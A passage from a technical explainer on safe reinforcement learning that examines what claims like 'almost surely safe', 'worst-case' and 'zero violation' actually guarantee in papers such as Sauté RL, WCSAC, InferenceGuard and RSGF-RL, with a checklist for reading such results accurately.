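which is simply the probability of at least one violation. Ganai and colleagues train a network to predict φ and use it to guide learning. For reporting, no network is necessary, because an experimenter can count the test episodes that contain a violation.

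Among the other 2026 papers, Mestres and colleagues plot the share of episodes with a violation, and the SBSRL paper reports the worst test trajectory in one simulated comparison. Sun and colleagues used only one training seed, so their standard deviations for FCPO don't measure how much training runs differ. These papers are too few to show what is usual in the field.

In 2023, Ji and colleagues sorted the episode costs from training into bands from "Strongly Unsafe" to "Strongly Safe" and plotted the share in each. PPO-Lagrangian had more results than CPO in both extreme bands, a difference that can disappear in an average. The version of PPO-Lagrangian with a PID controller had fewer strongly unsafe results than the standard version.

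Counting violations and reporting the highest cost require no extra training, but running more seeds does. An experimenter would need 59 runs without a failure to bring the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of unsafe runs down to 5%. Yang and colleagues report that one run takes about two hours on their workstation, so 59 runs of one algorithm on one task would take about 118 hours in sequence. Their entire set of experiments took roughly 400 hours, with many runs in parallel.

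## Almost surely and worst-case in titles: Sauté RL and WCSAC

A reader who sees "almost surely safe" or "worst-case" in a title will expect a guarantee about every run. *Sauté RL: Almost Surely Safe Reinforcement Learning Using State Augmentation* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) does impose its constraint on every run. Here "almost surely" applies to trajectories, whereas in RCPO it applied only to convergence. But the theorem concerns an exactly optimal policy under an infinite penalty. The experiments used a finite penalty and neural network policies, and a few trajectories exceeded the limit.

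Sootla and colleagues argue in the introduction that landing a plane safely with probability 0.99 may not be good enough. In the abstract they claim only that their approach "moves us closer" to satisfying constraints almost surely, but in the conclusion they write that "we ensure the safety constraints almost surely".

### A safety budget inside the state

An ordinary policy sees where the robot is, but not how much cost it has already run up. Sootla and colleagues therefore add the remaining budget, z, to the state. It starts at the limit d, and each step changes it to

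zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − c(sₜ, aₜ)) / γ,

where c is the safety cost and γ its discount factor. Dividing by γ rescales what is left, so the same rule works at every step. In the experiments they set γ = 1 for their own method, which makes z simply the limit minus the cost so far. With a limit of 25 and a cost of 1 per unsafe step, z is 0 after 25 unsafe steps and −1 after 26. Costs are never negative, so an agent that has overspent can't earn its budget back.

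Sootla and colleagues also change the objective. They minimise a task cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. Each step has its usual task cost while z is at least zero, but once z is negative, a penalty n replaces the task cost at every step.

Both changes go into a wrapper around the environment, so standard algorithms such as PPO, TRPO and SAC work with almost no modification. The agent can learn to take more risk when more of its budget remains. In one experiment, Sootla and colleagues drew the starting budget at random from between 5 and 100 during training, and the resulting policies could follow different limits.

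Now suppose the penalty is infinite. Policy B from the first section exceeds its limit in 2.5% of episodes, so its expected task cost is infinite. It would still be infinite if B exceeded the limit in only one episode in a billion. A policy can have a finite expected task cost only if its probability of exceeding the limit is zero.

This is essentially the whole proof of their Theorem 3. If the problem with the infinite penalty has an optimal policy with a finite cost, that policy stays within the budget with probability one. It also has the lowest expected task cost of all policies that do.

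The finite-cost condition fails whenever no policy is certain to stay within the budget. Sootla and colleagues mention normally distributed noise as meeting their technical assumptions about transitions, but such noise can give every policy a small chance of exceeding the budget, as the discussion of SBSRL explained. Every policy would then have an infinite expected cost, and the theorem would guarantee nothing. For their Safety Gym tests, they put the hazards in fixed positions because random ones might have made some problems unsolvable.

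### What a finite penalty can guarantee

A learning algorithm can't work with infinite costs, so the code uses a finite n, which makes a small enough risk worth taking. If exceeding the budget adds a total penalty of 1,000 and a shortcut saves 1, the optimal policy takes the shortcut whenever it raises the probability of exceeding the budget by less than one in 1,000. A total penalty of a million lowers that threshold to one in a million, but not to zero.

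Sootla and colleagues prove that the best achievable cost under a finite penalty n rises towards its value under the infinite penalty as n grows. They infer that a large n approximates the infinite penalty well in many practical cases, but acknowledge that there may be exceptions.

For an exactly optimal policy, a short calculation turns n into a probability. Suppose that task costs are between 0 and 1 per step and that some policy never overspends. That policy's total cost is at most 1/(1 − γ), where γ is now the discount factor for the task, so the optimal policy under the finite penalty can't cost more than this. If it overspends by step T with probability p, the penalties from that step on add at least p·n·γᵀ/(1 − γ). Therefore

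p ≤ 1 / (n·γᵀ).

Sootla and colleagues used n = 200 and γ = 0.99 for a double-pendulum task, which gives a bound of about 3.7% for the first 200 steps. This is a high-probability guarantee rather than an almost-sure one. It also assumes that the penalties continue indefinitely, but the pendulum's episodes ended after 200 steps, so exceeding the budget near the end of an episode incurred very little penalty.

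### Violations in the Sauté RL experiments

For most methods, Sootla and colleagues trained with five seeds and tested each policy on 100 trajectories. In a task where the agent swings up a pendulum, their versions of PPO, TRPO and SAC stayed within the budget of 30 on every test trajectory. They write in the caption that the algorithms "deliver safe policies with probability 1". The evidence for each algorithm is 500 trajectories without a violation, from five training runs. Even if the trajectories were independent, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate would be 0.6%.

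Sootla and colleagues varied the penalty n in the double-pendulum task, where the budget was 40. Raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of trajectories with unusual safety costs, but raising it to 10,000 or 100,000 increased the number. They attribute the increase to numerical problems, since ordinary task costs are between 0 and 1. The theory becomes exact as n grows, but training became less reliable at the largest values. For every n, the 95th percentile of the safety cost was below 40, so the differences concern only the few per cent of trajectories with the highest safety costs.

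Safety Gym was harder. These are the safety costs for a simple robot that had to reach a goal near an unsafe area, with a budget of 20:

| Method | Mean | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauté TRPO | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| CPO | 17.92 | 52 | 58.04 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 19.21 | 52 | 55.05 |
| CVaR-Lagrangian | 0.93 | 0 | 33.02 |

During training, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian both had a mean episode cost under the budget of 20, so they met an expectation-level constraint. But at least a tenth of their episodes had a cost of 52 or more, over two and a half times the budget.

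Sauté TRPO did much better, but its mean cost wasn't zero. If the figures describe a single pool of episodes, at most 1% of them had any cost, and those averaged at least 19. With a car-like robot, Sauté TRPO's mean was 0.22 and its 99th percentile was again zero, so the few episodes with a cost averaged at least 22. If the car's budget was also about 20, some of them exceeded it. Sootla and colleagues also report that a few trajectories violated the constraint in the separate tests after training. They state that their method doesn't address violations during training.

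The double pendulum also shows why Sauté RL constrains more than the average. Its dynamics are deterministic, but its starting state varies. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian learned to favour the task from some starting states and safety from others, and met the limit only on average. Sauté RL gives every starting state the same safety budget, so safe behaviour from one can't offset unsafe behaviour from another.

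### "Almost surely safe" responses from a language model

In *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) apply the same construction to chatbots. Their method, InferenceGuard, doesn't change the model's weights and instead searches among possible responses while the model writes. They write in the abstract that it "ensures LLMs generate safe responses almost surely, i.e., with a probability approaching one". "Almost surely" normally means a probability of exactly one, which is what their proof gives. "Approaching one" is weaker, and it doesn't specify what has to increase for the probability to approach one.

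The phrase is still in the title of the journal version, *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026).

A response starts with a safety budget of 10, and a cost model charges for harmful text as it appears. The language model writes in blocks of 32 tokens. For each block, the search does the following:

1. It samples a number of possible continuations, such as 128.
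2. It gives a large penalty to any continuation that has used up the budget, or that a small trained network, the critic, expects to use it up.
3. If every continuation fails, it samples again and avoids the tokens that failed at the same positions.
4. It keeps the best quarter of the continuations and goes on from there.

The algorithm retries a limited number of times and then proceeds with the continuations it has, so it can return a response that is over budget. Falling back to a fixed refusal would prevent this, provided the refusal itself stays within the budget.

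Like the one for Sauté RL, the theorem assumes an infinite penalty and an exactly optimal policy with a finite cost. The second condition is more plausible for text than for robots, because physical disturbances such as wind can't change a sentence, and a prompt usually has some harmless reply. But a search over 128 samples won't necessarily find the optimal response, or even a safe one.

Ji and colleagues tested InferenceGuard on Alpaca-7B and on Beaver-7B-v3, which already had safety training. They compared it with other methods, including a similar search that ranks continuations by a weighted sum of task cost and safety cost, as a Lagrangian method would.

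| Language model | Search | Average cost | Responses within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | 1.33 | 29.47% |
| Alpaca-7B | Lagrangian beam search | −1.28 | 52.43% |
| Alpaca-7B | InferenceGuard with critic | −1.01 | 91.04% |
| Beaver-7B-v3 | none | −2.89 | 75.89% |
| Beaver-7B-v3 | Lagrangian beam search | −4.21 | 87.35% |
| Beaver-7B-v3 | InferenceGuard with critic | −2.94 | 100% |

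With both language models, the Lagrangian search had a lower average cost than InferenceGuard, but InferenceGuard had far fewer responses over budget. Tracking the budget of each response clearly helps, though about one in eleven of Alpaca-7B's responses still exceeded it with InferenceGuard. Ji and colleagues give this result in their introduction, so a reader who gets past the abstract will know that the method isn't almost surely safe in practice.

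The 100% for Beaver-7B-v3 is impressive but has two limits. The dataset's test split has 3,400 prompts. If the test used all of them, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.09% for prompts of the same kind. More importantly, Ji and colleagues used the same learned cost model to train the critic, guide the search and score the results. The figure means that none of the responses selected using this model had a total above 10 when scored by the same model. In the RePO tests, GPT-4o judged far fewer responses safe than the cost model did, although on different prompts, so an independent judge might also disagree here. Ji and colleagues leave prompts designed to defeat the safeguards to future work.

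The theory also requires non-negative costs, which Ji and colleagues consider natural because harmful text incurs a penalty. But the average costs in the table are mostly below zero, which is impossible for a sum of non-negative costs. If negative costs also counted towards the budget, a harmless passage could offset a harmful one within the same response.

### The average over the worst episodes

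"Worst-case" has a different meaning in *WCSAC* (Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic, 2021), by Yang, Simão and colleagues. Sootla and colleagues describe it as extending earlier methods to SAC. Those methods limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst episodes, which make up a chosen fraction of all episodes.

If q is that fraction and C is the cost of an episode, then

CVaR = min over ν of { ν + E[max(0, C − ν)] / q }.

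The minimum occurs when ν is the cost that separates the worst fraction q from the rest. For policy B and the worst 10% of episodes, ν is zero, because more than 90% of episodes have no cost. The formula then gives a "worst-case" cost of 25/0.1 = 250, although every disaster costs 1,000. The figure is lower because the worst 10% contain all the disasters, which make up 2.5% of episodes, and another 7.5% in which nothing went wrong.

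The result depends heavily on the fraction:

| Worst fraction of episodes | CVaR of policy A | CVaR of policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the ordinary average) | 25 | 25 |
| 10% | 25 | 250 |
| 5% | 25 | 500 |
| 2.5% or less | 25 | 1,000 |

A limit on CVaR is an improvement over a limit on the average. If the worst 10% of episodes average at most 25, then the overall average is at most 25, and no more than 10% of episodes can exceed 25. Such a limit rejects policy B. But it accepts a policy whose unsafe episodes are as bad as policy B's and a tenth as frequent. If one episode in 400 is unsafe from beginning to end and the rest are entirely safe, the worst 10% average 1,000 × 0.0025/0.1 = 25, which is within the limit.

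Researchers also differ on whether α is the size of the tail or the fraction outside it, sometimes within a single paper. Sootla and colleagues give a formula that divides by 1 − α, so α = 0.9 refers to the worst 10%. In the procedure for their own CVaR method, however, α is the size of the tail, and they use α = 0.01 for the worst 1%. In their formula, 0.01 would mean the worst 99%, which is almost the ordinary average. For policy B, "CVaR at 0.1" is 250 if α is the size of the tail and about 28 if α is the fraction outside it.

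The CVaR-Lagrangian row in the Safety Gym table is for this method, not WCSAC. Its 99th percentile was 33, so the worst 1% of its episodes averaged at least 33 against a budget of 20. The method therefore exceeded even the CVaR limit in the training data, although it was much safer than CPO or TRPO-Lagrangian.

### The worst model in a set

In another common use, "worst-case" refers to uncertainty about the environment. The engineer specifies a set 𝒫 of possible transition functions and requires

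max over P in 𝒫 of E_P[C(τ)] ≤ d.

The maximum is taken over models, but the cost under each model is still an average. Suppose a robot takes 1,000 unsafe steps on a day when the floor is wet and none when it is dry. The engineer knows only that the floor is wet on between one day in 100 and one day in 40. Under the worst model, the floor is wet one day in 40, so the expected cost is 25 per day. The policy therefore meets a limit of 25 "in the worst case", even though it takes 1,000 unsafe steps on every wet day. SBSRL has the same kind of requirement, since the policy must meet the cost limit under every sampled model.

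This protects against the engineer's underestimate of how often the floor is wet, but it doesn't protect the person standing next to the robot on a wet day.

The two kinds of worst case are the same if the set of models is large enough. Suppose the engineer gives no probabilities and allows any sequence of wet and dry days. The set then includes a model in which today's floor is certainly wet, with an expected cost of 1,000. For a deterministic policy, a limit on expected cost under the worst model also limits the cost of every trajectory the set allows. The limit still applies only to an average over the policy's choices if the policy is random.

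### A constraint on every run

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, write a constraint that leaves no room for an average:

P(Σₜ Dₜ₊₁ ≤ Δ | S₀ = s) = 1.

Dₜ₊₁ is 1 if the agent suffers damage in step t and 0 otherwise, Δ is the total damage allowed in one trajectory, and s is a fixed starting state. With Δ = 25, policy A satisfies the constraint and policy B doesn't.

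Castellano and colleagues use a small example to show that the agent needs a memory. The agent can go left, which earns a reward but does one unit of damage, or right, which ends the episode. The best policy goes left Δ times and then right. A policy based only on the agent's current position can't take into account how many times the agent has already gone left. If it goes left with any positive probability, it might go left more than Δ times, so the only safe choice is always to go right. The solution is again to add the remaining budget to the state.

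Where Sauté RL relies on a penalty, Castellano and colleagues calculate which actions the agent can afford. Let k(s, a) be the smallest budget with which the agent can take action a in state s and still be certain of staying within it. Then

k(s, a) = max over possible next states s′ of [ damage on the way to s′ + min over a′ of k(s′, a′) ].

The maximum covers every next state with a positive probability, however small, and the damage term is 1 whenever damage is possible. The minimum is over next actions because the agent can choose its own. Suppose a corridor is flooded one time in 1,000, and wading through it does three units of damage. The expected damage is 0.003, but the corridor requires a budget of 3. An agent with two units left must stay out, even if the corridor floods only one time in a billion.

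The algorithm finds these budgets by starting with zero for every state and action and applying the equation repeatedly. Castellano and colleagues prove that this converges to the right values in an environment with finitely many states and actions. A policy satisfies the constraint if it never takes an action that needs more budget than it has left.

The calculation requires a correct list of possible transitions, but not their exact probabilities. Castellano and colleagues also show how to learn the budgets from an approximate model and bound how much data this takes. But data can miss a rare event. An agent would have to enter the corridor 2,995 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it flooded at least once. If the list of transitions comes from data, the guarantee usually holds only with high probability over that data.

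### Shields and safety filters

Software can also enforce such a rule on a policy trained without it. The shield that Alshiekh and colleagues proposed in 2018 checks the agent's actions against a given model and blocks those that could lead to an unsafe state. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues studied a similar method, the safety filter, in their 2026 paper *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*. They distinguish a shield, which uses a simplified model of the environment with finitely many states, from a filter, which works directly on the original states, which are often continuous.

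A car can be going too fast to stop before a wall while it is still some distance away, so blocking only the actions that cause an immediate failure isn't enough. The designer needs the largest set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever. For a finite model, a program can find this set by starting with all states that aren't failures and repeatedly removing any state in which every action might lead outside the set, until there are none left to remove.

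Suppose a car moves v metres per step, and before each move its driver can raise or lower v by 1, or keep it the same. A car with v = 4 that is five metres from a wall hasn't crashed yet, but it will, because braking takes another 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 metres. The procedure keeps this state in the set for two rounds and removes it in the third. At six metres, the car can just stop in time, so that state remains.

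The filter then allows an action only if every possible next state is in the set. At ten metres and v = 4, accelerating to 5 would leave the car five metres from the wall, but it would need ten to stop, so the filter replaces that action with an allowed one. Keeping the same speed leaves six metres, which is just enough to stop, so the filter allows it. Oh and colleagues call a filter perfect if it steps in only when an action could leave the set.

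With a perfect filter, their theorem covers every trajectory, including those during training. It holds for any learning algorithm and any policy, however bad. It assumes that the car starts inside the safe set and that the environment's rules don't change. Oh and colleagues describe the result as "categorical, rather than high-probability" avoidance of failure.

The theorem also shows that an agent that learns with a perfect filter, and keeps it afterwards, can get as close as desired to the best reward any safe policy could earn. This answers the common objection that filters make agents perform worse. The result holds because the filter never blocks an action that a safe policy could take. A stricter filter wouldn't have this property. In the Safety Gymnasium tests, Oh and colleagues observed no violations during training, and final rewards matched or exceeded those of agents without a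 filter.

A perfect filter is hard to build for a complicated robot. Some filters simulate the robot's next moves, and others use neural networks to approximate the safe set. An approximate set may include a state from which failure is unavoidable, and then the theorem no longer applies. A filter of this kind also needs disturbances with a known limit, because with normally distributed noise any action could lead to a failure and the safe set would be empty.

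### Leaving out "if the model is right"

A guarantee about every run is just as easy to overstate. Someone might shorten the result for safety filters to "the car never hits the wall" and leave out that this depends on the model of the brakes. Suppose the filter has let the car come within six metres of the wall at v = 4, and ice keeps the brakes from slowing it for one step. The car covers four metres in that step and three in the next, and crashes.

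A permissive filter is especially sensitive to such errors because it lets the agent go right up to the edge of what is safe according to the model. Designers can add a margin, for example by assuming weaker brakes, but the filter then also blocks some safe actions. A filter with the wrong model can allow the same fatal action every time, whereas an agent that learns on the real road with an expected-cost limit would at least count the crashes on ice, although the limit might allow some of them.

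Another assumption is that the list of failures is complete. A filter designed to avoid walls does not protect cyclists unless the designer also listed collisions with cyclists as failures.

Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) state such conditions carefully in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*. They define a risk score and prove that, for deterministic environments and policies, it is zero if and only if a trajectory stays safe forever. They also note that their code uses a smooth approximation, so a safe state's score is small but nonzero.

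To state the condition along with the claim, Oh and colleagues suggest using the operational design domain, which engineers already specify. It defines the conditions under which a system should never have a certain kind of failure. For the car, an accurate summary would be that it never hits the wall on dry roads if it starts with enough room to stop and its brakes work as specified.

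## How to check which promise a result makes

Summarizing a safety result accurately requires facts that are often scattered across a paper's problem formulation, theorem, experiments and appendix. The table gathers these facts for the seven cases and gives each headline in the researchers' own words.

| Case | Headline | Quantity limited | Averaged over | What any probability refers to | Policies covered | Main assumptions | Tests |
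|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | "zero constraint violation" | Expected discounted score, at least 0 | Trajectories, starting states, runs of the algorithm | None | The one returned at the end | A simulator that accepts any state and action; a policy that meets the constraints with room to spare | Simulated queue, mean of 200 runs |
| OptPess-LP (Liu and colleagues) and SBSRL (Vignola and colleagues) | "absolute safety with high probability"; "maintains safety throughout the learning process" | Expected cost of an episode | Trajectories, starting states | The learning run | Every one, from the first episode | A safe policy to start from; finitely many states, or a known bound on model error | SBSRL: simulations with five seeds, a model car with three |
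| CPO | "constraint satisfaction throughout training" | Expected discounted cost, up to the limit plus an error term | Trajectories, starting states | None | Each new policy, one update at a time | Exact averages; an update that has a solution | Simulated robots, means over five or ten seeds |
| RCPO | "converges almost surely" to a "constraint satisfying solution" | Expected cost | Trajectories, starting states | An endless training run | The limit policy | Shrinking step sizes; no local minimum of the cost above the limit | Six simulated robots, final average torque |
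| Safe RLHF | "control over the probability of generating harmful responses" | Expected harm score | Prompts, responses | None | The final model, as an aim without a theorem | An accurate cost model; users who write prompts like those in training | People judged 2.45% of test responses harmful |
| Zero-violation benchmarks (AutoCost) | Converged policies "in all environments achieve zero constraint violation" | Measured cost per episode, without a theorem | Episodes, layouts, seeds | None | Converged policies | Test layouts like those at work | Five seeds per environment |
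| Sauté RL | "we ensure the safety constraints almost surely" | Total cost of each trajectory | Nothing | Trajectories | An exactly optimal policy | An infinite penalty; a policy that is certain to stay within budget | Mostly five seeds with 100 trajectories each; a few exceeded the budget |

Six of the seven rows concern an average. Only the Sauté RL theorem sets a limit on individual trajectories, and it covers a policy that training may not find. In WCSAC, discussed in the section on Sauté RL, "worst-case" means an average over the worst episodes.

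In most of these cases, the researchers define their quantity correctly but omit a qualification elsewhere, and the omitted qualification varies. Bai and colleagues leave out the average in their conclusion. The phrase "Zero-violation Reinforcement Learning" in AutoCost's full title omits when the claim applies, which the abstract limits to converged policies. The SBSRL abstract's phrase about safety throughout learning omits both the average and the probability. For Sauté RL, the missing qualification is that the penalty must be infinite. A reader who checks only for a missing average would therefore misread some of these results.

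Related-work sections are a poor place to find out what a result guarantees. Vignola and colleagues list both CPO and Sauté RL as algorithms that "ensure safety only at convergence". But CPO's theorem bounds an average after each update, and the theorem for Sauté RL covers single trajectories of an optimal policy.

### Eight steps

1. **Find the constraint in the problem formulation and read its operator.** It usually comes soon after the introduction or the related work. Look for E, P, a maximum or "for all", and go by the formula rather than its name. Wachi and colleagues call one of their seven formulations a "state constraint", which sounds like a condition on every state. The formula limits the expected discounted number of visits to unsafe states.

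2. **List what each expectation or probability ranges over.** The definitions are normally next to the constraint. The theorem may add another average, as in the case of Bai and colleagues, whose outer expectation covers different runs of the algorithm. If a theorem holds "with probability at least 1 − δ", the start of its proof usually defines the event that has this probability.

3. **Check the sign of the cost and the limit.** The safest way is to put in an example. Bai and colleagues call g a "cost function" but require its average to be at least zero. In their queue experiment, they write that they want to maximise a reward, while the formula asks for a minimum. An empty queue scores 5 and a full one scores 0, so higher must be better. Then check whether good steps can offset bad ones and whether the limit is exactly zero.

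4. **See which policies the theorem covers.** Look for an index such as "for all k", which means every policy, or a bar over π, which often marks an average. A theorem may also cover only the last policy, or the one that endless training would approach. If it covers a single update, work out what remains after thousands of them.

5. **List the assumptions and decide which ones someone could check in use.** Include the footnotes. In the comparison table of Liu and colleagues, two algorithms have a constraint violation of 0, but a footnote adds that one of them, C-UCRL, assumes known transition probabilities. An operator can measure the average cost of a supposedly safe starting policy. Nobody can easily measure the bound on model error that SBSRL needs.

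6. **Compare the analysed algorithm with the one that ran.** Implementation details are often in an appendix, near words such as "in practice" or "instead". Check whether the code even uses the same constraint. Wachi and colleagues note that most work on keeping a whole trajectory safe with a given probability relies on approximations or extra assumptions, because the problem is hard to solve directly.

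7. **Read what the plots average and how many independent training runs they contain.** Captions also explain the bands around the curves, which can change within a paper. Vignola and colleagues report a standard deviation for one experiment, a 95-percentile interval for another and a standard error for a third.

8. **Try to build a policy like B that meets the theorem and still fails badly.** Put all the harm into as few episodes as possible. If an episode can cost at most C_max, a limit of d on the average lets a share d/C_max of episodes be as bad as possible, which for policy B is 25/1,000, or 2.5%. A limit on the average over the worst fraction q allows q·d/C_max, and a limit on the probability of failure allows δ. If the guarantee covers every trajectory, look for a failure that the model leaves out, such as ice on the road.

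### A worked example: the constraint

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres and colleagues, 2026) is a good test of the procedure because it isn't one of the seven cases and its safety example concerns whole trajectories. Mestres and colleagues extend an algorithm called RSGF-RL (robust safe gradient flow-based reinforcement learning) and use it to train a humanoid robot and a small drone.

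For step 1, the problem formulation has the constraint E[g₁] ≤ 0, where g₁ is a number for the entire trajectory. In the safety example, g₁ is −δ if every state is safe and 1 − δ otherwise. Its average is therefore the probability of at least one unsafe state, minus δ, and the constraint is the same as

P(s₀, s₁, …, s_T are all safe) ≥ 1 − δ.

This constraint uses an expectation, but the average of a yes-or-no quantity is a probability, so the constraint limits the share of trajectories that go wrong. The patrolling robot from the discussion of OptPess-LP would violate it.

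Step 2 reveals two probabilities. The 1 − δ in the constraint covers randomness in the starting state, the policy's choices and the environment. The safety theorem adds a second probability, 1 − Kδ̄, which covers randomness in the episodes from which the algorithm learns. Here K is the number of updates, and δ̄ is a separate, much smaller number than δ.

For step 3, a lower g₁ is safer, and the limit allows some failures. The experiments use δ = 0.1 for the humanoid and δ = 0.05 for the drone. An appendix lists the per-step cost as a "safety reward", although a higher value means less safety, so a reader who started there could get the sign wrong.

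### Which policies the theorem covers

Let V₁ be the expected value of g₁ for the current policy. In each update, RSGF-RL picks a change ξ to the policy's parameters. It chooses the one closest to the direction that improves the reward, subject to

αV₁ + ∇V₁ᵀξ + (β/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0,

where ∇V₁ is the gradient of V₁, and α and β are positive settings. A policy that is safely below the limit may use up a little of its room. A policy above the limit has to reduce its excess. The algorithm estimates V₁ and its gradient from simulated episodes.

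Mestres and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − Kδ̄, every policy θₜ from the starting one to the K-th update satisfies

V₁(θₜ) ≤ Πₜ·V₁(θ₀) + (1 − Πₜ)·c̄.

Here θ₀ is the starting policy, and Πₜ is the product of the factors 1 − αh over the first t updates, where h is the step size. The margin c̄ allows for errors in the estimates. If the starting policy is safe, every later policy leaves the safe set with probability at most δ + c̄. The theorem therefore covers every policy in the run, which answers step 4.

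Two earlier papers on the same approach show why it matters whether a probability applies to one update or a whole run. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) describes an "anytime" guarantee as returning a safe policy whenever the algorithm stops. The result in its abstract is that each update turns a safe policy into another safe policy with at least a chosen probability. If that probability is 99%, the policy is only guaranteed to stay safe through 100 updates with a probability of at least 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (2025) also describes its reliability in terms of "the next iteration", and leaves probabilistic constraints to future work.

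Under the 2026 theorem, a longer run needs a smaller δ̄ to keep the same overall confidence. The walking robot's training took roughly 8,000 updates, so overall confidence of 95% would require δ̄ to be about six in a million. That requirement alone would not make the number of episodes impractical, because δ̄ appears inside a logarithm in the formula for that number.

"Almost surely" also appears in the paper, in a separate convergence theorem. It refers to an endless training run, in which some of the policies approach an approximate solution of the constrained problem. As with RCPO, it doesn't describe single trajectories.

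### What the assumptions require

For step 5, the most informative formula is the one for the margin:

c̄ = ζ + ε + (√n·ζ′ + ε)² / (2α(β − L·h)).

ζ is the largest bias in the estimate of V₁, ζ′ is the largest bias in each component of its gradient, and n is the number of parameters in the policy. ε is the permitted sampling error, L measures how quickly the gradient can change, and h is now the largest step size.

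The humanoid experiments use α = 0.00002 and β = 1, so the last term multiplies a squared error by at least 25,000. The walking policy's network has more than 40,000 parameters, so a bias of 0.00001 in each component of the gradient would add about 0.1 to the margin, as much as δ. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that they have no tight bounds on these biases.

If there were no bias and a margin of 0.05 were acceptable, the theorem would require at least 11 million episodes for every update, with δ = 0.1 and 95% confidence over 8,000 updates. The walking experiment used 2,048 simulated robots for 32 steps (0.64 seconds) each.

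The small α also makes the guaranteed recovery slow. With the experiment's step size of 0.5, the theorem guarantees only that an unsafe policy loses 0.001% of its excess per update, so 92% of the original excess could remain after 8,000 updates. This part of the theorem matters because an untrained humanoid probably falls over in nearly every episode. If it fails every time at first, the bound after training would still allow it to fail in 93% of episodes, even with a margin of zero. The drone's settings guarantee much faster recovery, halving the permitted excess about every 46 updates.

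The theorem also assumes that each update has a solution. This is one of the few assumptions a user could check, because the code can record whether each update had one. When there is no solution, the algorithm only tries to reduce V₁, and the theorem no longer covers the run. The safety theorem has its own step-size condition, which depends on L, but Mestres and colleagues don't report a value for L.

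The largest assumption is that the real robot behaves like the simulated one. All the training took place in simulation, so "throughout training" refers to simulated robots, and the 1 − δ probability applies to the real robot only if that assumption holds. Mestres and colleagues randomised friction, disturbances and sensor errors to make the policies more robust, but the theorem doesn't bound the robot's behaviour after transfer to hardware.

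### What the code limits instead

Step 6 matters here because the robots trained on a cumulative cost instead of the yes-or-no condition. An unsafe step adds 1 − δ/(T + 1) to the cost, and a safe step subtracts up to δ/(T + 1), where T + 1 is the number of steps. The amount subtracted shrinks near the edge of the safe set to encourage the robot to keep its distance.

The humanoid's 10-second episodes have 500 steps, so with δ = 0.1 the penalty for an unsafe step is 0.9998 and the reward for a safe step is at most 0.0002. The limit allows an average of no more than 0.1 unsafe steps per episode. Without discounting, this limit would imply the original constraint, as the first section explained, and would be much stricter about long failures.

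But the experiments use a discount factor of 0.99, which by the paper's own conversion raises the bound on the probability of failure from 10% to about 300% for the humanoid. For the drone, whose episodes have 1,000 steps, the bound rises from 5% to about 11,500%. Bounds above 100% give no information, although Mestres and colleagues show how to tighten the limit to compensate.

The code may be safer than the conversion suggests. It estimates the cost from stretches of 24 or 32 steps and restarts the discounting at each step, so late parts of an episode probably count for more than they do in the conversion. However, the conversion doesn't describe an estimate made this way.

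Using PPO is less of a problem. PPO's estimate of the reward gradient is biased, but the safety theorem depends only on estimates of the constraint, and the code replaces any proposed PPO update that doesn't meet the estimated constraint. The theorem also applies only to stretches of training in which the limit stays the same, and in the crawling task the height limit falls from 0.3 to 0.2 metres during training.

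### What the robots did

For step 7, the training plots show the share of episodes with a violation, the same quantity the original constraint limits, averaged over five seeds. Every episode with a violation raises this share, however safe the other episodes are, but a seed with few violations can still offset one with many in the average.

The humanoid had to walk without dropping too low, leaning too far or letting its centre of pressure leave the area between its feet. RSGF-RL had substantially fewer violations than ordinary PPO and eventually earned a similar reward. In the squatting task, it was safer than both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. Ordinary PPO with a safety penalty did about as well as RSGF-RL if the experimenters chose the penalty's weight correctly. In the drone task, RSGF-RL kept the violation rate low throughout training. A violation there meant coming within 0.1 metres of an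 obstacle or the edge of the arena, not necessarily hitting it.

These results are good evidence that the method reduces violations in simulation, but the evidence from the real robots is weaker. Mestres and colleagues report that the drone "successfully avoids obstacles" and provide pictures and videos, but they don't give the number of flights. Showing with 95% confidence that a policy fails in at most 5% of flights would take 59 flights without a failure (see the section on benchmarks). "Collision-free" in the abstract is best read as describing the demonstrations.

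### A robot that passes and still falls

As an example for step 8, a humanoid that walks perfectly in nine episodes out of ten and falls down a flight of stairs in the tenth meets the original constraint with δ = 0.1. So does one that always falls from a particular starting pose, if a tenth of episodes begin in that pose. The constraint counts leaning slightly too far and crashing as equally unsafe, so it doesn't limit how bad the failures are.

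A version of policy B that was unsafe at every step in 2.5% of its 500-step episodes would also pass. It would fail the code's cost limit, applied without discounting, because it would average 12.5 unsafe steps per episode, 125 times the permitted 0.1. But a robot that was unsafe at every step in one episode out of 5,000 would meet that limit.

The theorem supports a statement about whole trajectories, within its margin and under its assumptions, but it doesn't certify the policies on the two robots. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge this by putting "towards" in the title and devoting a section to the gap between theory and practice. An accurate summary would be: "With high probability over training, every policy leaves the safe set with a probability of at most δ plus a margin for estimation error. The robot experiments used a different cost and settings outside the theorem."

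### Model sentences

The sentences below do the same for other kinds of result. A writer should replace "the limit" and the symbols with the paper's own numbers and name the main assumptions.

| Kind of result | Summary in one line |
|---|---|
| Average over runs | Averaged over runs of the algorithm, the returned policy's expected cost is within the limit; a single run or episode may exceed it. |
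| High probability of a safe average | With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy used during learning has an expected cost within the limit; single episodes may exceed it. |
| Bound on each update | If the algorithm solves the update exactly, the next policy's expected cost exceeds the limit by at most the stated error. |
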